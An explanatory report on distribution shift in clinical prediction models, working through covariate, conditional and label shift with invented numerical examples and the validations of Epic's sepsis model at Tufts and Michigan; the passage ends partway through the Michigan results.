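# Distribution shift in deployed clinical prediction models: changed inputs, changed outcomes and the COVID-19 case

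## Clinical prediction models and the ways their data can change

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of a diagnosis or a future event. Its developers fit it to patients from certain hospitals and certain years. Doctors then use it on later patients, often in other places, who always differ somewhat from the original group. Statisticians call this difference distribution shift, or dataset shift. The new patients may be older or sicker, or the same blood results may now go with a lower chance of death because treatment has improved. Either change can produce the same fall in accuracy, but they require different tests and corrections. The COVID-19 pandemic brought both within months, as it changed who came to hospital, how staff tested and treated them, and the disease itself.

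### From patient records to an alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment with fluids and antibiotics is associated with lower mortality, so hospitals want early warning of sepsis. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American electronic health record company, released a model to predict it. The first version was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic fitted it to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The second version, released in 2022, uses many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the trees before it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey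 and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Epic's own count in August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version in real time and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

Training begins with the records of past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. Each record contains inputs, X (age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medications), and an outcome, Y, which here is whether the patient developed sepsis. Y depends on a rule that someone has to write for deciding which past patients count as septic. Epic at first relied on billing codes, which a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* criticized as imprecise on their own. For the second version, Epic used criteria from Sepsis-3, a consensus definition. A patient meets them when staff have ordered both antibiotics and a body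 fluid culture and the patient's organ dysfunction score has risen by at least two points.

A fitting algorithm then searches for the function of X that best matches Y across all these records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which uses 66 features drawn from 900 candidate variables. Every 15 minutes, the software computes a new score between 0 and 100 for each patient. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability. Each health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score reaches it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment for sepsis. Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation.

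The risk threshold for intervening should follow from the medical consequences. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the arithmetic for models that output a probability. A doctor who intervenes at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine needless interventions for every needed one, and so treats the benefit of a needed intervention as nine times the harm of a needless one.

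The second version ran at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston, in the autumn of 2024, with its scores hidden from staff. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays (3.3%). Tuttle and colleagues found that the score crossed a threshold of 25 in 62% of the stays with sepsis, a median of two hours before onset, and in 12.4% of the stays without it.

Those percentages describe past patients. Treating them as a forecast for next month's patients assumes that the training data and the data after deployment follow the same joint distribution, P(X,Y), which describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) calls this assumption implicit in all supervised machine learning, the fitting of models to examples with known answers. If the distribution stays the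 same, an error rate measured on a large sample of patients kept out of training will recur, apart from chance variation. This is no longer guaranteed once the distribution changes, as it had when one American hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020.

### Three ways for the joint distribution to change

Call the population that supplied the training data the source, and the population on which the hospital uses the model the target. Distribution shift is any difference in P(X,Y) between the two. To say what has changed, it helps to split the joint distribution into factors, which can be done from either end:

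P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The bar means "given". One can draw a patient's inputs from P(X), then draw the outcome at the rate for patients with those inputs. Or one can draw whether the patient has sepsis from P(Y), then draw the pulse, temperature and blood results that septic (or non-septic) patients tend to have. Both splits are mathematically valid, whatever the direction of cause and effect.

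Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a hospital opens a geriatric ward. Its inpatients are now older and have more chronic illness, but the chance of sepsis for an 82-year-old with a given set of vital signs and blood results is the same as it was the year before.

Under **conditional shift**, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), changes. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for analysing shifts in health data, gives the example of a new treatment that alters the course of a disease, so that patients with the same inputs as before have different outcomes. Changing the definition of Y can also change P(Y|X), even when patients' health stays the same. For example, a hospital that switched from billing codes to Sepsis-3 to define sepsis would immediately produce a conditional shift.

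Under **label shift**, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector. It is trained in August on chest X-rays from the past year, during which 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January, the detector flags 5% of patients. An outbreak has made pneumonia more common, but the disease still looks the same on an X-ray.

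Under label shift, when the outcome becomes more common, P(Y|X) nearly always changes too. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence during an epidemic. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of having the disease equal the odds in the population multiplied by a likelihood ratio, P(X|Y=1)/P(X|Y=0), which measures how much more typical the patient's inputs are of people with the disease than of people without it. Label shift changes the population odds but not the ratio, so every patient's odds change by the same factor. If sepsis went from 3.3% of stays to 7%, the factor would be about 2.2, and a patient's risk of 20% would rise to about 36%. Label shift is therefore an unusually simple kind of conditional shift to correct, since it only requires multiplying every patient's odds by the same number.

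Researchers have never agreed on names for these kinds of shift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected the definitions in use and found that most authors took covariate shift to mean a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed, but Cieslak and Chawla had used the term for a change in P(Y|X). Conditional shift is also called concept shift, concept drift or outcome shift, and label shift is also called prior shift or prevalence shift. "Data drift" is used even less consistently. Dombrowski and colleagues found some authors using it for changes in P(X) alone and others for a change in any part of the joint distribution.

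Papers disagree about whether a change in P(Y|X) counts as concept shift only when P(X) stays fixed. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use this strict definition, as do Moreno-Torres and colleagues for problems in which the inputs cause the outcome. It leaves no name for a change in both. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such cases aside in 2012 because they considered them rare and impossible to solve. A hospital in a pandemic cannot set them aside, because its patients and their outcomes change at the same time. This report therefore uses conditional shift for any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes, and covariate shift only for a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed.

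### What the performance measures measure

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change it, even though a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then seem safe.

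Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of all the patients given a risk of 20%, for example, about one in five should have the outcome. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 in the 894 women in Van Calster and colleagues' worked example, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. Another common check is the calibration slope, where a value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk.

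Three further measures depend on the threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whose score reaches the threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whose score stays below it. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts raised for patients who have the outcome, which matters to a nurse answering the alarm. Per 1,000 stays at Tufts, the alarm fired for 20 of the roughly 33 with sepsis and 120 of the 967 without it. Of the 140 alerts, 20 were therefore correct, a PPV of roughly 14.5%.

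The AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall") at every possible threshold. Many researchers prefer it to the AUROC when the outcome is rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule on mathematical grounds, and add that the AUPRC can favour improvements in subgroups where the outcome is more frequent. A more basic problem is that the AUPRC is hard to compare between hospitals or years, because its baseline depends on prevalence (the share of patients with the outcome). A model that ranks patients at random has a precision equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so its AUPRC is higher where the outcome is more common.

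The table below shows a hypothetical change in prevalence alone at Tufts, where sepsis becomes about twice as common but septic and non-septic patients each look as they did before. The first five figures at 3.3% come from Tuttle and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from them.

| Measure | Sepsis in 3.3% of stays | Sepsis in 7% of stays |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 62% |
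| Specificity | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 27% |
| False alerts per true alert | about 6 | about 3 |
| Precision-recall area of a random ranking | 0.033 | 0.07 |
| Actual risk behind a prediction of 20%, if calibrated at 3.3% | 20% | 36% |

When only the prevalence of the outcome changes, AUROC, sensitivity and specificity stay the same because they are calculated from rates within each group, patients with the outcome and patients without it. PPV, the area under the precision-recall curve and calibration change because they depend on the proportion of patients in each group.

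PPV reliably rises with prevalence only when nothing else changes, which is rare in real populations. Among the Tufts patients over 69, sepsis occurred in 7.0% of stays, the same as in the table's right-hand column, but the PPV was 13.7%, half the table's figure. Specificity in this group was only 67.8% because older patients without sepsis often had high scores. P(X|Y) therefore differed along with P(Y), and the AUROC was 0.75. Among patients under 34, sepsis occurred in only 0.7% of stays, yet the PPV was 22.9% because the alarm hardly ever fired for patients without sepsis.

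Measured performance also depends on how scores are counted, even when the data haven't shifted. The AUROC of 0.86 was calculated from one score per stay, which was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated the same stays hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%. Comparing a per-stay figure from last year with an hourly figure from this year would therefore make performance seem to have collapsed when it had not.

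### What the old records are still good for

When a model's performance falls, the hospital has many old records with known outcomes but few new ones. Whether the old records are still usable depends on which factor has changed.

Under covariate shift, old records can still be used to refit the model. Lipton and colleagues credit Shimodaira (2000) with the standard correction, which multiplies each old record by an importance weight, the ratio of the target density to the source density at that patient's inputs. If patients over 80 with kidney disease are three times as common in the target population as in the source, each old record of such a patient counts three times in the refitting. Because the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed, the weighted records can stand in for the new population. The two populations must overlap, since weighting cannot make up for kinds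 of patients missing from the source.

Under conditional shift, the old outcomes are out of date. Suppose a new treatment has halved the risk for patients with certain inputs. Old records of these patients then bias the fitted risk towards its former value, and giving those records more weight increases the bias. If the change is a pure label shift, weights based on the outcome instead of the inputs will correct for it. Otherwise, the hospital needs new outcomes or outside knowledge of how the risk has changed.

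A hospital often has to choose between assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift before the new outcomes arrive, and it can't tell from the new inputs alone which assumption is right. Lipton and colleagues note that with labelled data from the source and only unlabelled data from the target, correction is impossible without some assumption about how the joint distribution changed. In their pneumonia example, the detector flags 5% of patients in January, up from 0.1%. If the hospital assumes covariate shift, the predicted risk for each X-ray is as accurate as before, and more patients have worrying X-rays. If it assumes label shift, the predicted risks date from a time when pneumonia was rare, so the detector understates the risk in doubtful cases and the true rate is probably above 5%.

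## What each kind of change does to a model

Covariate shift can lower a model's AUROC even when every risk it predicts is correct. A hypothetical model sorts patients into two groups, with risks of 5% and 40%, and both figures are exactly right. A hospital has 1,000 patients, half in each group, so 25 of the 500 low-risk patients and 200 of the 500 high-risk patients have the outcome. The AUROC compares each patient who has the outcome with each patient who doesn't. In 54.5% of these pairs, the patient with the outcome is in the high-risk group and the other is in the low-risk group, so the model ranks them correctly. In 41.2%, both are in the same group, which counts as half a success, and in the other 4.3% the order is wrong. The AUROC is therefore 0.545 + 0.206, or 0.75.

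A second hospital treats sicker people, with 100 patients in the low-risk group and 900 in the high-risk group. The risk within each group is the same as before, so 5 low-risk and 360 high-risk patients have the outcome, and the model remains as well calibrated. But nearly everyone now has the same score, so about 84% of the pairs are ties and the AUROC falls to 0.57. An alarm that fires for the high-risk group has a positive predictive value of 40% at both hospitals, but its specificity drops from 61% at the first to 15% at the second.

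For any model whose predicted risks are all correct, the AUROC depends on two quantities:

AUROC = 1/2 + D / (4π(1 − π))

Here π is the prevalence of the outcome and D is the average difference in risk between two patients picked at random. At the first hospital, two random patients belong to different groups half the time, and their risks then differ by 0.35, so D is 0.175. At the second, D is only 0.063 because the patients are more alike, so the model has less variation in risk to use in telling them apart.

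*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a model with correct risks stays calibrated under covariate shift, and shows that its AUROC will usually change. Two populations in the paper's simulation have the same average risk, one in three, but risks vary more in one than in the other. The simulation's parameters imply an AUROC of about 0.65 in the more varied population and 0.61 in the other.

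The AUROC can also rise in a new population. According to van Amsterdam, this happens when patients' risks become less concentrated around 50%, but the two-group example shows that this rule of thumb can fail. A hospital with 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients has risks much further from 50% than the first hospital, but its AUROC is lower (0.70 versus 0.75).

### When a model is right only on average

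A model is safe from covariate shift only if its predictions are right for every combination of inputs, and few models are that accurate. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model gives everyone aged 65 and over a risk of 10%, but the true risk is 6% at ages 65 to 79 and 18% at 80 and over. In the source population, two thirds of these patients are under 80, so 10% of the whole group have the outcome, as predicted. In the target population, two thirds are 80 or older, and 14% of the group have the outcome. The risk at each age has not changed, so this is a pure covariate shift, but the model now underestimates the group's average risk.

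Whether such a model was ever calibrated depends on the definition. It was calibrated by the usual one, given in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), because 10% of the source patients with a predicted risk of 10% had the outcome. Van Amsterdam's paper formally defines calibration the same way, but his proof relies on a stronger condition, that the prediction equals P(Y=1|X=x) at every value x found in the source. He does note that if a model's error varies with X, its average calibration will generally change too. A good calibration plot at the training hospital is therefore weaker protection than readers might infer from the theorem.

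Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that when only the population changes, a predictor of the true risk is equally valid in both places, but a model too simple for the data can go wrong. The common remedy, they say, is to reweight the data using importance weights. In the age example, each old record of a patient aged 80 or over would count twice, and each record of a younger patient would count half. Refitting the same crude model on the reweighted records would give the correct average of 14%. A model with separate risks for the two age bands would not need weights.

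The same thing happens when a developer fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The line fits best where the source has the most patients. If the target's patients lie further along the curve, they fall into what Dombrowski and colleagues describe as a region where the model performs poorly. Even a flexible model has no examples to learn from beyond the range of the training data, and Castro and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees its performance there.

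### Wrong risks and a steady AUROC

Conditional shift makes predictions wrong even if the model was perfect to begin with. In the first hospital, 500 patients have a 5% risk and 500 have a 40% risk. If a new treatment halves everyone's risk, the model still predicts 225 outcomes, but only about 112 occur. The AUROC falls only from 0.75 to 0.72, because the high-risk group is still at higher risk than the other group. If doctors instead give only the high-risk group a very effective treatment that cuts its risk to 4%, the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order and the AUROC falls to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

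Label shift changes risks more predictably, since by Bayes' rule it multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor. If the outcome at the first hospital doubles from 22.5% to 45% of patients, the factor is about 2.8. The risk then rises from 40% to 65% in the high-risk group and from 5% to 13% in the low-risk group. The high-risk group also grows from 50% to 61% of patients, because most patients with the outcome belong to it. The risk stays the same only for patients whose inputs already put it at 0 or 1.

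A treatment that multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds. If the model was correct before, its calibration slope stays at 1 and only the overall level of its predictions is off. A treatment that helped some patients more than others would usually change the slope as well.

The table compares these cases. All the numbers are invented or calculated from invented ones, and the model predicts 5% and 40% in every case.

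| Change | Share of patients in low / high group | True risk in low / high group | Average predicted risk | Observed rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 50% | 5% / 40% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.75 |
| Covariate shift: more high-risk patients | 10% / 90% | 5% / 40% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 0.57 |
| Conditional shift: treatment halves every risk | 50% / 50% | 2.5% / 20% | 22.5% | 11.25% | 0.72 |
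| Conditional shift: treatment for the high-risk group only | 50% / 50% | 5% / 4% | 22.5% | 4.5% | 0.47 |
| Label shift: outcome twice as common | 39% / 61% | 13% / 65% | 26.5% | 45% | 0.75 |

If AUROC were the only measure, the reserved treatment would look most worrying, followed by the covariate shift, even though every prediction under that shift is correct. A model that predicts twice the true risk would look only slightly wrong, and a model under label shift would not look wrong at all. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. Van Amsterdam contrasts emergency department triage, where staff mainly need patients in the right order, with managing cardiovascular risk, where the doctor needs the risk estimate itself to be accurate.

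### Risk factors and signs of disease

In the table, the outcome becomes more common under both covariate shift and label shift, and more patients fall into the high-risk group. Knowing how the data come about helps to decide which description fits. Following a taxonomy by Fawcett and Flach, Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate prediction problems in which the inputs cause the outcome from those in which the outcome causes the inputs. They place medical diagnosis in the second group, since a disease produces its symptoms. They define covariate shift only for the first group and label shift only for the second. The algebra doesn't require this restriction, but there is a good reason to expect each shift where they put it.

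A cause can become more common without any change in what it does. Van Amsterdam's example is a model that predicts a heart attack or similar event within ten years from a patient's age and whether they have diabetes. If the model moves from a general practice to a diabetes clinic, far more of its patients will have diabetes, but diabetes presumably does the same harm to their arteries, so P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. For a model that predicts a cause from its effects, his example is diagnosing stroke from a brain scan. A specialist stroke centre sees more strokes than an ordinary hospital, but a stroke looks the same on the scan in both, so P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not.

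The causal direction is not always obvious, and it can depend on where the labels come from. Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone edits the image. If the label would then be different, the image causes the label. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change a laboratory's biopsy result, so with biopsy labels the disease causes the image. A dermatologist who labels the mole "suspicious" by looking at the photograph might well label the edited one differently, so in that case the image causes the label. With biopsy labels, one should look for changes in how common the disease is or in how it appears. With visual labels, the likelier changes are in who gets photographed and in how strictly dermatologists label.

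Sepsis doesn't fit either category because some inputs, such as age and chronic illness, make it more likely, while others, such as a fast pulse and abnormal blood results, are among its effects. If a hospital admits older patients and nothing else changes, the risk for someone of a given age with given signs stays the same, but that risk goes up if an outbreak raises the infection rate at every age. The Sepsis-3 label requires antibiotics and cultures, which doctors order partly because they have seen fever and a fast pulse, so some of the inputs also help to cause the label.

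Some evidence suggests that the causal direction matters in practice. Van Amsterdam used a published review of cardiovascular models, with 1,170 external validations of 342 models, to compare each model's AUROC in its original study with its AUROC elsewhere. If prognosis mostly runs from cause to effect and diagnosis from effect to cause, the AUROC should vary more for prognostic models. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1), but only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were of diagnostic models. The review also had no usable figures on calibration, so he could not test the other prediction, that calibration changes less for prognostic models. Other reviews have found that the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests vary with prevalence, which would not happen under a pure label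 shift.

He argues from the theory that if a model's AUROC and calibration both stay the same at a new hospital, this proves that the hospitals were not meaningfully different, and so says little about how robust the model is. It would be more reassuring if one changed and the other did not. "Proves" is too strong, because he also describes a covariate shift that leaves the AUROC unchanged, in which some patients' risks move towards 50% and others move away from it. Still, when a validation study reports that nothing changed, it is useful to check whether the patients differed at all.

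### The same change with another input

So far X has stood for a fixed list of inputs, but adding one input can turn a conditional shift into a covariate shift. The following example uses invented numbers but resembles what happened to the sepsis alerts that one American hospital paused in April 2020.

Before the pandemic, a hospital has 1,000 patients with fever, 200 of whom have bacterial sepsis. A model whose only input is fever correctly estimates their risk at 20%. Then 1,000 patients with COVID-19 arrive, all with fever, and 50 of them have bacterial sepsis. Now 250 of the 2,000 patients with fever have sepsis, so P(Y|X) has fallen to 12.5%, which is a conditional shift. If the alarm goes off for every fever, the number of false alerts for each true one rises from four to seven.

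Suppose X also includes the result of a COVID-19 test that is never wrong. Patients with fever have a risk of 20% if the test is negative and 5% if it is positive, and neither risk has changed. Only the share of patients with a positive test has changed, from none to half, so the same events at the same hospital now count as a covariate shift.

The hospital still needs new outcomes, just as it would after a conditional shift. Under covariate shift the old records are still valid, but they include no patients with COVID-19, so a model could not learn the 5% from them. The importance weight for these patients would be a half divided by zero. Even if the test result had been an input from the start, the model's predictions for patients who tested positive would be guesses that depended on the fitting algorithm.

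A less reliable test leaves part of the conditional shift in place. Suppose it misses 200 of the 1,000 patients with COVID-19, and that these 200 have sepsis as often as the other 800. Then 1,200 patients have fever and a negative test, and 210 of them have sepsis, a risk of 17.5%. This is closer to the old 20% than 12.5% was, but still lower.

COVID-19 is here an unmeasured variable, U, that affects both the input X and the outcome Y. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) analyses this situation in general. If U becomes more common, P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) can all change at once, while the joint distribution of X and Y for any given value of U stays the same. Differences in U can even reverse the relationship a model learns. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rose with the input within each of several environments, but the average level of U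 differed between them, and a single line fitted to all the data sloped downwards.

This affects which inputs a developer should choose. Van Amsterdam suggests using only causes of the outcome, or only its effects, so that either the calibration or the AUROC is dependable. But in a benchmark of 16 tabular datasets, Nastl and Hardt found that models did better with all the available inputs than with only the causal ones, on both familiar and new populations. Reddy and colleagues propose that the extra inputs help because they carry information about U. A loss of smell, for example, would partly stand in for a missing COVID-19 test. The two positions are compatible, because van Amsterdam's assumes that no important common cause is missing from the inputs. Hospital records usually do lack something important, which favours the wider set. But a stand-in for U is useful only if U varied in the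 training data, so loss of smell could not have played this role in a model trained on data from before 2020, when no patient had COVID-19.

### When staff order different tests

Hospital records depend on what staff choose to measure, and those choices can change even when the patients don't. *DeepJoint* (Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues, 2022) explains why the choices carry information. Staff may test less often when they think a patient is improving, they may repeat a test because the first was inconclusive, and a missing result may mean that they didn't think the test was worth doing. A model can learn from these testing patterns without seeing the reasons behind them.

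Lactate is a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital has 1,000 patients and doctors order the test for 200 of them. Sepsis is present in 60 of the tested patients and 16 of the 800 untested ones, so the order alone indicates a risk of 30%, compared with 2% for patients without one. The hospital then starts testing more widely, and staff also test 400 of the other 800 patients. If 2% of these have sepsis, the tested group now has 68 cases among 600 patients, and its risk falls to about 11%. The same 76 patients have sepsis under both policies, but a model that had learned to treat the order as a warning would now overestimate the risk for most of the tested patients.

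*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) defines clinical presence shift as a change in what staff measure and when. It distinguishes the inputs that could be observed, X, from those that are recorded, X*. A change in the pattern of testing alters both P(X*) and P(Y|X*), even if P(X) is stable and so is the risk given X and the pattern of testing. The model receives only X*, so it faces a covariate shift and a conditional shift together. Castro and colleagues describe a related problem in medical imaging, called acquisition shift, in which a different scanner produces a different picture of the same anatomy.

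One common response is to withhold the pattern of testing from the model because it reflects local habits, but the model still depends on that pattern. If a model takes lactate as an input, someone has to fill in a value for each untested patient, and under the old policy those were mostly patients who doctors thought were well. Chen and colleagues argue for modelling how values go missing, so that a model remains stable when that pattern changes between hospitals or over time. Jeanselme and colleagues agree, and tested this view on data from 31,692 intensive care patients in Boston, using 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict later survival.

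Their test compared weekdays with weekends, when staff ordered fewer tests for patients who went on to do well. They trained one version of each model on weekday admissions and another on an equal number of weekend admissions, then evaluated both on the same held-out weekend patients using the C-index, a counterpart of the AUROC for survival times. The two versions differed by 0.016 on average for a neural network that ignored the pattern of testing. The gap was 0.011 both for a network that included the pattern among its inputs and for their own design, which learns to predict the next tests alongside survival.

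These differences are too small to be conclusive. The standard deviations of the gaps were between 0.009 and 0.012, about twice the improvement. Each gap is also an absolute difference, so chance alone would make it positive even if a model lost no performance when moved from weekdays to weekends. Weekend patients also tend to have worse outcomes, so the groups may have differed in more than test ordering. The experiment gives little reason to think that hiding the pattern of testing protects a model, and only weak evidence that modelling the pattern does.

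## Differences between the training hospital and the deployment hospital

A hospital that adopts a model built elsewhere usually differs from the training hospital in its scanners, laboratory tests, record software and treatment habits, as well as its patients. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that provides a checklist for hospital staff, sorts the causes of shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour. One of its co-authors chaired the committee that switched off the University of Michigan's sepsis alerts in April 2020. Because the letter groups changes by cause, a single group can include both covariate and conditional shifts. The table below relates each cause to P(X) and to the risk at given inputs.

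| Group | Source of difference | Example | Do the inputs change? | Does the risk at given inputs change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Laboratory assay | More sensitive troponin test | Yes | Yes |
| Technology | Scanner | Different make of X-ray machine | Yes | Often |
| Technology | Record-keeping | New software or diagnosis codes | Yes | Yes |
| Population and setting | Case mix | City hospital takes over rural practices | Yes | Only if the records omit a relevant difference |
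| Population and setting | Disease frequency | More pneumonia at one hospital | Yes | Yes, unless the inputs explain it |
| Population and setting | Treatment policy | Wider use of statins | Only if treatment is an input | Yes, unless treatment is an input |
| Behaviour | Test ordering | Standard set of tests for every admission | Yes | Usually |
| Behaviour | Outcome definition | New billing codes for sepsis | No | Yes |

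New equipment can change the risk associated with an input even when the patients are the same. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin into the blood. According to the supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence", older troponin tests were positive almost exclusively during a heart attack, while newer ones are also positive in various other conditions. A hospital with the newer test will record more positive results, and each will be weaker evidence of a heart attack.

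A change in record software can also make a model perform worse. Nestor and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance fell suddenly when the hospital replaced one data system, CareVue, with another, MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. When they changed how they prepared the inputs, the model worked with both systems. This was enough because the new system had changed how the patients' condition was recorded, but not how that condition related to their survival.

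New diagnosis codes are harder to translate. Ellis and colleagues examined claims for more than 18 million adults from around the time American insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. In one in six diagnostic categories, the recorded prevalence immediately changed by more than 20%. The switch can affect any model that uses these codes as inputs or as its outcome.

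The supplement also gives two examples of models that did worse in a new setting. A model for rheumatoid arthritis had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where its developers built it and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. A system for diagnosing cataracts was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. Differences in case mix, treatment and record-keeping may all have contributed to these falls, and a single pair of figures for each model isn't enough to separate their effects.

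Treatment changes the outcome more directly. Pate and colleagues (2020) found that predictions of cardiovascular risk in England had become miscalibrated over time, most plausibly because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol. If the model uses recorded statin use as an input, part of this conditional shift becomes a covariate shift, as with the COVID-19 test in the earlier example.

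Payment rules can quickly change recorded outcomes. After the American Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, Gohil and colleagues found that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold and those of sepsis on admission 3.8-fold, while reported mortality among these patients fell, probably because hospitals began to apply the codes to milder cases. Patients with the same inputs had become more likely to receive a sepsis code, which changed the risk that a model of coded sepsis has to predict. The change also affected models that use the sepsis code as an input to predict death, because the code was now associated with a lower risk.

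Testing habits matter because of clinical presence shift, described above. Agniel and colleagues (2018) found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more useful to a predictive model than the result. Finlayson and colleagues warn that risk scores may rise artificially if a hospital starts ordering such tests routinely for all patients.

### How a shortcut forms in medical images

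An image often carries traces of where it came from, such as its contrast or a label in the corner. If these traces correlate with the diagnosis in the training data, a model can learn them instead of the disease, which researchers call a shortcut. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays pooled from hospitals with different rates of the disease. The networks failed to generalise to outside hospitals where pneumonia was more or less common.

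An example with invented numbers shows how pooling can cause this. A developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, 300 of which show pneumonia, and 1,000 from hospital B, 20 of which do. The scanner at hospital A leaves a faint mark on every image. Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on these 2,000 images, and the mark helps because 30% of the images with it show pneumonia, compared with 2% of those without it. The mark also looks the same every time, whereas pneumonia varies in size, position and density, so the network may need fewer examples to learn the mark than to learn the signs of pneumonia.

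The developer then tests the network on new images from the same two hospitals. The mark still predicts pneumonia there, so the test does not expose the problem. A network that had learned only the mark would have an AUROC of 0.76. Calculating the AUROC separately for each hospital would reveal the shortcut, because all images from the same hospital would get the same score and both AUROCs would be 0.5.

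At a third hospital with only one type of scanner, the mark is on every image or on none, so it cannot help rank the patients. If this hospital has hospital A's scanner but hospital B's rate of pneumonia, the network predicts a 30% risk for patients whose average risk is 2%. Real networks usually learn something about the lungs as well, so their performance falls less than this.

The problem is worse when patients with and without the disease come from entirely different places. If all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital and all the others from another, a network could reach an AUROC of 1 by recognising the hospital alone. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) reported that models for detecting COVID-19 on chest radiographs had learned to recognise the source of the image.

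Two older studies tested for shortcuts more directly. Badgeley and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained to detect hip fractures from X-rays had also learned to recognise the scanner's make and model and the date of the order. Its performance dropped significantly when they compared patients with and without fractures who matched on these variables. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial melanoma detector on the same skin lesions before and after someone marked the skin with a surgical pen, and found that specificity differed by up to 40%. Because the lesions were the same, this is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a fall in accuracy at another clinic would be.

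### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

A sepsis model can similarly learn a hospital's habits from its doctors' orders. The best-known case is the first version of Epic's sepsis model. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published what they described as its first independent validation, using records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019.

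They counted a hospital stay as a sepsis case if it met either of two definitions. One was the surveillance definition of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The other required diagnosis codes plus two signs of widespread inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the alarm went off in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

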